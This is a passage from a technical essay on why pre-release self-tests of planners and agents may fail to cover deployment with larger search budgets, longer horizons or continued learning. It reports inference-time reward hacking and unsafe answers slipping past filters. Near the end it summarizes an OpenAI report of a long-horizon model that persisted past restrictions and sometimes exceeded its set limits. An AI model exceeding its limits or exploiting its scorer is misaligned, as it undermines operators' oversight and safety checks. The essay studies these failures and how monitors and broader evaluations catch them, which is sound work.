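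If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

candidates. With means that differ by 1 and standard deviations that differ by 0.3, n* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2 instead, it is about 270,000. A test with a handful of candidates could show the same early improvement in both cases, because at that budget the means matter most.

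Yano and colleagues scored up to 10,000 answers per problem with several published reward models. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a pattern that makes accuracy decline once the number of answers is large. With more answers, accuracy rose steadily for some combinations of problem set and model and fell for others.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward of best-of-N either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as the number of candidates grows. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. To find the threshold, a developer needs a calibration set for which both the predicted and the true reward are known.

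This rise and fall was already familiar from earlier work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then chose answers with the small models and scored the choices with the large one. For best-of-n, the true reward followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n ),

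where d measures how far the selection shifts the answers away from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment that went up to n = 60,000. This is evidence that a developer can sometimes forecast the effect of a larger budget from a smaller one. But the distance d grows only from about 2.4 to 3.2 over this sixtyfold increase, so the forecast extrapolates less far than the change in n suggests. Such a forecast also requires the true reward at many budgets, which was easy for Gao and colleagues to get because their judge was itself a model.

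### Where a wider search helped

More candidates also make it more likely that the planner finds a rare good plan. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a perfect world model. At each of n steps only one of A actions is right, and the planner draws m plans at random. At least one of them is right throughout with probability

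1 − (1 − 1/A^n)^m.

With ten actions, three steps and 1,000 plans, this probability is about 63%, and 5,000 plans would raise it above 99%. The formula has the same form as the one for the failure probability in the two-plan case, with a rare good plan in place of a rare bad one, so a larger search budget makes finding either kind more likely.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* compared a small search of 320 candidates per plan with a large one of 9,000. On Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block to a target, the success rate of a single plan with JEPA-WM rose from 12.5% with the small search to 67.4% with the large one. The last round of candidates contained a working plan in 26% of episodes after the small search and 69% after the large one. With the small search, the planner failed mostly because it had no working plan to choose.

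The improvement came from the better candidates the search had reached by its last round, and choosing the one with the lowest predicted cost added almost nothing. After the large search on Push-T, the lowest-cost candidate and one drawn at random from the last round both succeeded 66.7% of the time. After the small search, the lowest-cost candidate succeeded 18.1% of the time and the random one 1.8%. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that predicted cost carries less information about true cost late in a search.

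The same paper reports that success on Wall with DINO-WM rose from 16.0% to 64.6%, whereas Tian and colleagues saw it fall. Both results can be right, because success could peak between the two budgets the paper compared and still be much higher at 9,000 candidates than at 320. The world models also differ, since the developers of JEPA-WM trained this version of DINO-WM as a baseline. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, the cross-entropy method lost 14% of its solved problems on Wall with JEPA-WM and 52% with the original DINO-WM.

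A wider search can help less when the planner replans often. On PointMaze, where a ball has to roll through a maze, the larger budget raised JEPA-WM's success rate from 61.8% to 77.1% when the planner made a single plan. When the planner took a new observation and replanned every five steps, the same increase in budget raised the success rate only from 89.6% to 91.0%.

More rounds of search also helped in another pushing experiment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, used a small learned model that predicts the block's position and angle directly. Their planner replanned every four steps and solved an average of 16.8 of 64 tasks with two rounds and 34.2 with eight. Going from 64 to 128 candidates per round made no difference. They chose the comparison of rounds after seeing the data, but the 95% interval for the gain, 11.2 to 23.7 tasks,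 is far above zero. When the simulator replaced the learned model, two rounds solved 42 tasks, so model errors and too little search both reduced the number of tasks solved.

For language models, changing only the reward model that scores the candidates can determine whether a longer search returns more unsafe answers or fewer. Wachi and colleagues gave an open language model 714 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and sampled 256 answers to each. With one reward model, the share of returned answers that passed the filter but were judged unsafe by a separate classifier rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, applied to the same answers and the same filter, it fell to 6.8%. Both results are far from the certain failure in the theorem, which assumes unlimited candidates and an unfavourable tail.

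Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, reports that extra search reduced success in a very small experiment. A small learned network improved a plan for Push-T step by step. Chen varied the number of steps for a single decision partway through the task, keeping everything before it and the rules for everything after it the same. With 4, 8 and 12 steps, the planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. The cases came from eight scenes with two world models each, and outcomes changed in only one scene. In that scene, success turned into failure with both world models, even though the predicted cost fell from 19.7 to 10.3 with one and from 21.7 to 7.5 with the other. The other seven scenes gave the same outcome at every number of steps, so the experiment cannot establish how often this happens.

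Search can also worsen performance when the world model is accurate. Chang and colleagues compared two learning algorithms for simulated robots, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 normally plans three steps ahead and uses a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, for later steps. MR.Q normally acts without planning. Compared with acting without a planner, using the same planner improved TD-MPC2's performance on 12 of 17 tasks but worsened MR.Q's on 16 of them, although the two models predicted the next state about equally well.

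The problem was in the value function, which had learned from actions that differed from those the planner chose and overestimated the reward that would follow. When Chang and colleagues made the planner use the lowest of ten value estimates, along with a few smaller changes, MR.Q with planning outperformed all the other algorithms on three of four groups of tasks. The planner also ran during training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving a finished system more search. It does show that the error region can lie in the estimate of a state's value, where a developer who only checked predicted states against real ones would not find it.

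### What a test at a smaller budget covers

Search budgets are likely to grow after release because computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Newer and more efficient models can account for part of that fall, so the cost of running an unchanged planner would fall more slowly. But where more search improves results, as it did on Push-T, the operator has a reason to spend the savings on longer searches.

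Suppose that a best-of-N planner had a clean self-test with N candidates per decision, and that after deployment it draws kN from the same distribution, on the same mix of tasks. Its chance of choosing a candidate in the error region is then at most k times what it was in the test. If the kN candidates are divided into k groups of N, each group's winner falls in the error region with the same probability μ as in the test. The overall winner is also the winner of its own group, so it falls in the region with probability at most kμ. This holds for any region, so the reach ratio C is at most k.

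After 1,000 test decisions without a failure, each using 100 candidates, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the deployed planner uses 1,300 candidates, the bound rises to 3.9%, and with 16,900 it rises to 51%. The true rate can be much lower, and can even fall as the number of candidates grows, as it did with the second reward model of Wachi and colleagues.

In the two-plan case, though, a small rate stays close to the limit. If the unsafe plan comes up once in 100,000 samples, a planner with 100 candidates picks it in 0.1% of decisions, and a test of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of missing it. With 1,300 candidates, the planner picks it in 1.3% of decisions, or about 13 in every 1,000.

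k does not limit C for the cross-entropy method or tree search, because they use the scores of earlier candidates to choose later ones. Extra rounds can therefore lead the planner to plans it would almost never have drawn in the test. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but their theorems do not cover these methods.

On the Wall task, searching for more rounds can lower the planner's success rate. The published procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent replan. At that setting, the planner solves 88% of the problems by its second plan, and the round-trip check adds only one point, so a self-test would give little reason to repair anything. The first plan alone solves 54% of the problems after 10 rounds of search, but only 39% after 30 rounds with the same world model. Replanning might make up for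 some of that loss, but a test at 10 rounds doesn't measure how much.

A test is more informative if the developer measures true success at several search budgets, up to the largest that is practical to run. If success with best-of-N has already started to fall, Khalaf and colleagues' result implies that it will keep falling, provided their conditions hold. If success is still rising, it may keep rising or start to fall just beyond the tested range. The developer should also record each budget in candidates and rounds, because a time limit allows more of both on a faster machine.

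## What do longer plans and tasks change?

A larger search budget lets a planner compare more plans of the same length. A longer horizon makes each plan longer, which weakens a self-test because the world model's errors can add up over more steps and the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. But a planner that looks only five steps ahead doesn't account for a goal or danger twenty steps away.

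### How errors add up over steps

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far a model's forecast can drift from reality. It measures the error of one predicted step by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real world give to any event. Suppose this error is at most ε at every step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the predicted and real distributions of states overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε)^H of it remains after H steps. The predicted chance of any event over those steps is therefore off by at most

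1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ εH.

Errors in total reward grow faster. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the expected reward after t steps is off by at most εt. Adding these limits over a plan of H steps gives

ε·H(H − 1)/2,

or about εH²/2. The table works out both limits for ε = 1%, along with the tighter versions that follow from counting the overlap exactly.

| Largest possible error when ε = 1% | H = 10 | H = 100 |
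|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event, simple limit | 10 points | 100 points |
| Chance of an event, tighter limit | 9.6 points | 63 points |
| Total reward, simple limit | 0.45 out of 10 | 49.5 out of 100 |
| Total reward, tighter limit | 0.44 out of 10 | 36.6 out of 100 |

At 100 steps, the simple limit on the chance of an event no longer rules anything out. A very ordinary error can reach the tighter limits. For example, a robot might earn 1 for every step it stays on a walkway. It has a 1% chance of slipping off at each step and earns nothing after it slips, but its world model leaves out slipping. Over 10 steps, the model predicts a total of 10, and the robot earns 9.56 on average. Over 100 steps, the model predicts 100, and the robot earns 63.4 on average. Lobel and Parr use an example of this kind to prove that no better general limit exists.

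Total variation is a poor measure for a model that predicts a position as a number, because it counts a forecast one millimetre off as completely wrong. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure that, for such a model, equals the distance between the predicted and the real next state. Its limit on the error in a plan's value is again a sum over steps, multiplied by a constant for how sharply the value changes between states.

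### Average error and error everywhere

Lobel and Parr's result requires the error to be at most ε in every state. A test measures only the average error over the states its runs visited. A model with an average error of 0.1% could be slightly wrong everywhere, or perfect in 99.9% of the visited states and completely wrong in the rest. In the second case, even a ten-step plan can fail every time if it passes through one of the bad states.

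For a plan fixed in advance, an average error is enough, as long as the average covers the states the plan visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a proof in which the error in a plan's predicted value is the sum of one-step errors over the states visited when the plan is carried out. If the new plan has a reach ratio of C, its average error per step is at most C times the tested average. The simple limit on the chance of an event then rises from εH to CεH. With an average error of 0.1%, ten steps and C = 10, the limit is 10 percentage points instead of 1. A longer horizon raises H, and it can also raise C by leading the system to states seldom visited during the test.

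But a planner uses the model's predictions to choose its policy. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the bound on the error in a fixed policy's predicted value, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the chosen one's. Nobody knows before the search which policies these will be, so a guarantee requires the model's error to be small in every state that any candidate policy could reach.

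Xiao and colleagues simulated a four-room maze with a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. A test whose runs stayed in the first three rooms would measure zero error, however many runs it included. That result would no longer apply once the horizon was long enough for a plan through the fourth room to look attractive. In their experiment, a learning algorithm that looked the same number of steps ahead everywhere failed badly. An algorithm that looked further ahead only where the model had been accurate outperformed both that algorithm and one that used no model.

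### The number of possible plans

With ten possible actions at each step, lengthening a plan from five steps to ten raises the number of possible plans from 10^5 to 10^10. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) names this growth and the accumulation of errors as the two obstacles to planning for long tasks. It proposes planning at several timescales, so that a plan with a few large steps guides one with many small steps.

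The growth in the number of possible plans makes a search much less thorough. A planner that examines 9,000 different candidates covers 9% of the five-step plans but less than one in a million of the ten-step plans. The number of adversarial plans can also grow. If one plan in a million is adversarial at either length, there is probably none among the five-step plans, but there are about 10,000 among the ten-step plans.

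These extra adversarial plans matter because the cross-entropy method and similar searches favour plans with low predicted costs, so more adversarial plans give such a search more chances to end at one. They do not make a randomly drawn candidate more likely to be bad. A test of five-step plans that found no problems would provide no evidence about most of the extra plans.

### Why a shorter horizon can give better plans

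A planner with an inaccurate world model can sometimes do better by looking less far ahead than the task requires. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as a form of overfitting, in which a procedure with too many options picks one that fits chance patterns in its data.

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the planning horizon. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so the planner looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The task has its own discount factor, γ_eval, for judging the result, but the planner may use a smaller one.

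Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one world model, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is best whatever the model predicts about the next state, and errors in those predictions don't affect the planner's choice. As γ rises, predictions about later states can change the choice, and more policies could be optimal. When γ is close to 1, this number is at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

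Suppose the planner knows the rewards and has estimated its world model from n observations of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value it loses compared with the best policy is at most

R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n) ),

where R_max is the largest reward for one step and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ.

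The left-hand term is the loss from looking less far ahead than the task requires, and it falls to zero when γ reaches γ_eval. The other term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate, so the sum is usually smallest at some intermediate horizon, which lengthens as the model improves. This second term depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. Most of its growth with γ comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which becomes 100 times larger when the horizon goes from 10 steps to 100.

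The bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. When γ_eval is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, no policy can lose more than 100, but the left-hand term alone is 90 when γ is 0.9. The experiments are better evidence that the effect is real. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and estimated models from between 5 and 50 short recorded runs. As the horizon grew, the real reward rose and then fell, while the reward predicted by the estimated model kept rising. A developer who judged these plans by the model's predictions would therefore have chosen the longest horizon. The best γ was on average well below the task's own 0.99, and it increased with the amount of data.

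They found the same pattern when the model was accurate but the search was limited. On RockSample, a standard test problem about a rover collecting rocks, they ran Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated runs per decision. Reward was highest at an intermediate depth each time, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. An operator who can run more simulations after release therefore has a reason to plan further ahead too.

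A planner may also search further after deployment because its data improve. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, reproduced the result on a small random problem and then mixed accurate prior knowledge into the estimated model. The planner lost less, and its best horizon became longer. They propose rules that slowly lengthen the horizon as a system gathers experience across related tasks. These rules are reasonable for performance, but a system that follows them will eventually plan further ahead than it did in any test before release.

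### What happened when researchers lengthened the horizon

*HaM-World* (2026), which describes a latent world model for simulated robots, includes the experiment closest to a change after release. It kept the trained model fixed and changed only the planner's horizon, which was six steps in training. The planner took a new observation and replanned at every step. The table gives the total reward on four tasks.

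| Task | 6 steps, as trained | Best horizon tried | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

On Cartpole, where a cart has to swing a pole upright, looking further ahead helped a little. On Finger, where a simulated finger spins an object, it cut the reward by 86%. The planner performed normally on both tasks at six steps, so a test at that horizon could not have distinguished them. The planner also used the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, so the losses may come partly from searching a smaller share of the possible plans, and not only from accumulated error.

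The same paper compares the accuracy of its world model, HaM-World, with that of TD-MPC2. HaM-World had the smaller error on all four tasks after three and five predicted steps, but the larger error on all four after 20. On Finger, its error grew from 0.72 at three steps to 11.55 at 20, while TD-MPC2's grew from 3.48 to 3.90. A developer who chose between the models by their short forecasts would therefore pick the one that is less accurate at 20 steps.

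In *ProWorld*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 66%, 78%, 74%, 68% and 60% at horizons of 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 predicted steps. They attribute the low score at three steps to plans too short to show progress, and the decline after five to accumulated error. On their robot-arm task, each predicted step covers five actions, and the goal comes from 25 actions later in a recording. If the comparison used that task, as the matching top score suggests, a horizon of five steps was just long enough to reach the goal.

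Longer horizons did less harm when the system trained with them. In *VIGOR* (2026), a model-based learner reached similar final rewards on two simulated tasks with horizons of 3, 5 and 10 steps, although it learned more slowly with the longer ones. The planner's horizon shaped the experience the model learned from. If an operator lengthens the horizon after training, the model hasn't learned from the experience that the longer horizon would have produced.

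A short horizon can also cause failure. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners on 16 simulated manipulation tasks that took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. With a horizon of five steps, the planner succeeded in 30% of episodes. With a horizon of 30 steps, it succeeded in 47% using the same total computation and 52% using six times as much.

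To check whether prediction errors were to blame, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. The success rate of a planner with a five-step horizon still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from 5 steps ahead to 20. With the learned model, the success rate at 20 steps was 40%. The weakness was in the planner's score, which rewards getting physically closer to the target. A good plan may first have to move away, for example to bring the gripper into position, and the score can't distinguish this detour from a mistake when the planner searches only five steps ahead.

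Failures on distant goals can look like accumulated error but have a different cause. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of LeWorldModel on a two-room task. The two versions with the most accurate one-step predictions planned worse than random actions when the goal was far away. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traced this result to the predicted cost, which is the squared distance between the predicted state and the goal in the model's internal representation. This cost stops growing once the agent is about 80 units from the goal and shrinks beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal can lower it.

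Singh then replaced the planner's measure of distance to the goal and left the world model unchanged. Success on goals from 100 steps later in a recording rose from 26% to 98%, the same rate as for goals 25 steps later. The errors came from the original distance measure and showed up only with distant goals. A developer who blamed long forecasts might have retrained the world model, which was already good enough.

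### Plans scored at a step that is never executed

Some planners carry out only the first K steps of an H-step plan before replanning. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that these planners often score the plan by its predicted state at step H, a step they never carry out.

Suppose a robot plans 25 steps, carries out the first 5 and then replans. It may choose a plan that wanders for 15 steps before heading for the goal, because plans are scored only on the robot's predicted position at step 25. The next plan may also begin by wandering. The robot can therefore keep postponing its arrival, even if its world model is accurate and each plan would reach the goal on time.

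Vesessook and Yang instead scored plans at step K, the last step the robot carries out before replanning. This fixed the planner on Push-T and the two-room task. Adding a penalty at every step helped on a broader set of tasks. Neither change was enough for mazes where the direct route to the goal is a dead end. The best planner of this type reached 26.5% on those mazes, while a planner that first chose intermediate waypoints reached 79% to 93% on one such task.

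This gap between scoring and execution widens when an operator lengthens H but keeps K the same. The gap may explain part of the decline seen in horizon comparisons, which researchers attribute to accumulated error. To distinguish the two causes, a developer can repeat the test and take the score at an earlier step.

### How replanning limits the damage

A fresh observation replaces the predicted state with the real one, so errors accumulate only between observations instead of over the whole task. With ε at 1%, the predicted chance of an event could be off by up to 63 percentage points in a single plan for a 100-step task. If the robot makes a new ten-step plan every ten steps, each forecast is off by at most 9.6 percentage points. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists methods that periodically return to observed evidence among the remedies for compounding error.

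In experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues, replanning after every step helped more with a longer horizon. It raised success from 23% to 30% with a five-step horizon, and from 36% to 52% with a 30-step horizon. The largest gain came from combining replanning with nearby intermediate goals. When the planner received goals five steps ahead, taken from an expert's run, it succeeded in 76% of episodes with a five-step horizon. A robot on a new task would need another source for those goals.

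Replanning corrects the robot's estimate of where it is, but the next action still depends on a forecast over the full horizon. That is why the HaM-World planner could lose most of its reward on Finger even though it observed the real state before every action. New observations also come too late when an action cannot be undone. In Aguilar Martín's missing-wall example, the cart stays stuck even though it replans at every step.

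Frequent replanning during the self-test can also hide a weakness. On the PointMaze task in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, for example, the planner did better with replanning than with a single plan. If such a planner later had to execute more actions between observations, perhaps because of a slow camera, its success rate could fall even if the model and the search stayed the same.

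The developer therefore needs to record three lengths with a test result: how far ahead the planner looked, how many steps it carried out before replanning, and how long the whole task lasted. The result applies most directly to a deployment that matches all three.

### Language-model agents on longer tasks

A language-model agent writes out its reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and continues. Unlike a planner, it does not usually search an explicit world model, so evidence about such agents applies to planners only by analogy. The two are similar in that developers also test these agents with limits on how long they may work, and users may later let them work for much longer.

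The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has measured how much those limits matter. In tests described in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), it gave agents increasing budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Agents solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks (self-contained computer security exercises) only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks needed as many as 50 million. An evaluation capped below 10 million tokens would have recorded all of them as tasks the agent could not do.

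AISI also estimated each model's time horizon on these tasks, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget. The trend in time horizons among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

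Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Short tasks in the same evaluation can finish well within the cap, so the average score may look sound even if the cap left too few tokens to test the long tasks properly.

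Extra tokens did not help on HealthBench, a set of health questions, where every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that longer work helps mainly when an agent can check its own results, for example by running code, and does little when feedback is weak or missing. A developer who capped the token budget in a test therefore has some basis for guessing which results might change with a larger one, but would have to run the longer test to be sure.

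A token budget also combines the number of steps an agent takes with the amount of thought before each step, which are separate in a planner. The agent can spend its tokens on either, and it can make one long attempt or several short ones. AISI's results show that agents demonstrate more ability with a larger total budget, but not that the gain comes from task length alone.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), an earlier study by AISI with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. By that rule, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds a little more than four such gains. A run at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average, which many users could afford, but a tester pays for many tasks, each run several times. According to the study, its samples were too small to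 establish exact success rates, and other researchers' results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company gave some staff access to a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model took kinds of unwanted actions that the evaluations before deployment had missed. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes went beyond the limits set for it.

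OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the new model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because a series of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve even when each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

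OpenAI concluded that evaluations are most useful when their runs resemble those in deployment, including in length. The case supports that advice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. The model was new and had been trained to persist, while the existing evaluations dated from models that worked for shorter periods. OpenAI also gave no failure rates for short and long runs of the same model, so it's unclear how much of the problem a longer test could have caught.

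## What does learning after release change?

Learning after release changes the world model or something else the planner relies on, whereas a longer search or horizon leaves the tested world model unchanged. A self-test covers one fixed pair of world model and planner, so a system that keeps learning can become a pair the test didn't cover, even if the product's name stays the same.

### What can change under the same name

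A planner's choice of plan depends on the world model's predictions, the candidate plans that the search proposes, and the score that ranks them. Learning can alter all three. A warehouse robot that retrains its world model overnight will make different predictions in the morning. If it learns to use a lift, its search can propose plans that it couldn't before. If it adjusts its score to customers' ratings, it may rank the same plans differently.

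| Change after release | What it alters | Where the old test result still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Updated weights | Predictions, and also proposals or scores if the update covers those networks | Only where the effect of the update has a known limit |
| Stored memories | The starting point for predictions and, in language-model agents, the proposed actions | In runs where the system retrieves nothing new |
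| New tools or skills | Proposals, and the range of actions that the model has to predict | In runs where no plan with the new tool scores better than the old choice |
| Adaptation within one long context | Predictions and proposals, until the next reset | In runs with histories like those in the test |

New weights usually come with a new version number, which reminds the developer to test again, but the other changes can happen without one. A world model that keeps a running summary of recent observations may infer from several skids that the floor is wet, and predict longer stopping distances until someone resets it. Adapting this way is useful, but if every test run started from a reset and lasted 25 steps, the tests did not cover the model's predictions after 2,000 steps.

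### An update that lowers the average error

Suppose the robot's warehouse has aisles and one loading ramp. In the test, 98% of the robot's steps are in the aisles and 2% on the ramp. After release, the robot works only in the aisles for a month, and the operator retrains the model on that month's recordings. The network uses the same weights for both areas, so retraining can change its predictions for the ramp, and the new data has no ramp recordings to correct them.

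| | Wrong predictions before the update | Wrong predictions after it |
|---|---|---|
| Aisles | 2% | 0.5% |
| Ramp | 1% | 40% |
| Average over the new recordings | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average over the old test steps | 1.98% | 1.29% |

Both averages improve. The new recordings contain no ramp, so they can't show the damage. The old test steps include the ramp, but it has so little weight that its error could reach 74% before the average became worse than at the start.

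The planner can turn this rare error into a common one. Suppose a delivery costs 10 by the aisles and 14 by the ramp, where the robot has to move slowly. The old model predicts both costs correctly, so the planner takes the aisles. The updated model treats the ramp as flat floor and predicts a cost of 8, so the planner takes the ramp for every such delivery. In terms of the earlier bound, the error region has grown and the reach ratio has risen, and the clean test result doesn't account for either change.

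### What a limit on the update would preserve

Part of the old result can still hold if there is a limit on how much the update changes the predictions. If the update changes each plan's predicted cost by at most η, a plan that was cheapest by more than 2η remains cheapest, because its own cost can rise by at most η and any other plan's can fall by at most η. In the example, the aisle route was cheapest by 4, so any limit below 2 would have kept it cheapest, but the update lowered the ramp's predicted cost by 6.

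This argument applies only if the planner compares the same candidates before and after the update, as best-of-N sampling does with the same random seed. The cross-entropy method may compare different ones, because it uses the scores of earlier candidates to generate later ones.

The limit can also apply to single steps. If the old and new models' one-step predictions never differ by more than 0.1% in total variation, the simulation lemma implies that their predictions for any event over 25 steps differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. As before, the limit has to hold in every state that a candidate plan could reach.

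An update can raise the failure rate by at most the probability that a run queries the model at a point where the old and new versions disagree. This follows from the same argument as Aguilar Martín's upper bound on the play cost. If 1% of runs make such a query, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs rises from 0.3% to 1.3%. This limit is most useful for a world model written as a program, where an edit may change a single rule. An update to a neural network slightly changes almost every prediction, so nearly every run makes such a query and the limit is too loose to be useful.

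Wang and colleagues propose checking whether two versions of a world model lead to different decisions that matter for safety, such as which plans are feasible or which one is safest. That check would catch the ramp error despite the better average, as long as it includes a choice between the ramp and the aisles.

### Forgetting in systems with world models

*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment similar to the ramp example. A simulated robot arm learned six tasks, such as opening a door and pressing a button, one after another in the same room. Its planner, the cross-entropy method, had no learned parts, and the experimenters supplied the score for each task, so learning changed only the world model's predictions.

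When the system updated its model on the current task alone, it learned each new task well but forgot the old ones. At the end, its success rate averaged 24.9% over the six tasks, compared with 73.1% for a system that retrained on all its past data. Discouraging changes to weights that earlier tasks had relied on raised the average only to 40.0%, which was not enough to preserve the behaviour. Keeping a sample of old data raised it to 61.8%.

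A different kind of model reached 72.9% without storing the old data. Its first layer is fixed and turns each state and action x into a long list of features φ(x), most of which are zero. The system learns only the final weights W, by minimising

Σ ‖φ(x)W − y‖² + ‖W‖²/λ,

where y is the observed change in state, λ sets how strongly the method favours small weights, and the sum runs over every step so far. The solution depends on the past only through two running totals, so old experience keeps its influence after the system has discarded the recordings.

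Old experience can also be out of date. If part of the environment changes, a model that trains on all its past samples keeps learning from some that are no longer accurate. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes deleting old samples only when new ones have been collected nearby. The model can then learn the change without forgetting the places it has not revisited.

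Checking only the world model after an update can miss a loss elsewhere in the system. Nijjer studied agents that learn a world model and use imagined experience to train an actor, a network that chooses actions directly (*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, 2026). The agents learned four small grid-world tasks in turn and kept all their recordings. On the task that suffered most, the world model still distinguished successful steps from others as well as it had originally in all three runs, but the agent's average reward ended between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6.

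In another experiment, Nijjer froze the actor after one task and let the world model keep learning without the old recordings. Reward on the first task fell to 0.07 or less in all three runs. The actor's weights had not changed, but the internal codes it received from the world model had. An update to the world model could likewise worsen the candidates that a planner draws from a learned policy, even if the policy network itself doesn't change.

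The lost skill could be recovered when the world model had retained what it had learned. Nijjer froze that model and trained the actor to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined runs. This restored the skill in all three cases with no new experience. The tasks were small, with three runs per condition, and the agents did not search at decision time.

### Learning that removes errors

A system that learns after release can also correct errors that the self-test missed. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. A language model writes a program that predicts the effect of each action, and a planner uses this program to search for actions that lead to a reward. The system then carries out the plan and compares the results with the predictions.

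If the predictions hold, the plan reaches its reward. If one fails, that is evidence against the program, so the system stops, gathers a few related observations, and has the language model rewrite the program to fit the whole record of the game. Fitting the whole record guards against the forgetting in the ramp example, because a revision that no longer predicted earlier observations correctly would fail the check.

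With this system, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 1.5% to 78.4%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.5% to 84.3%. The score measures how efficiently the player completes levels compared with a human. These gains come from the whole system, including the planner, so they don't measure the repair step's effect separately.

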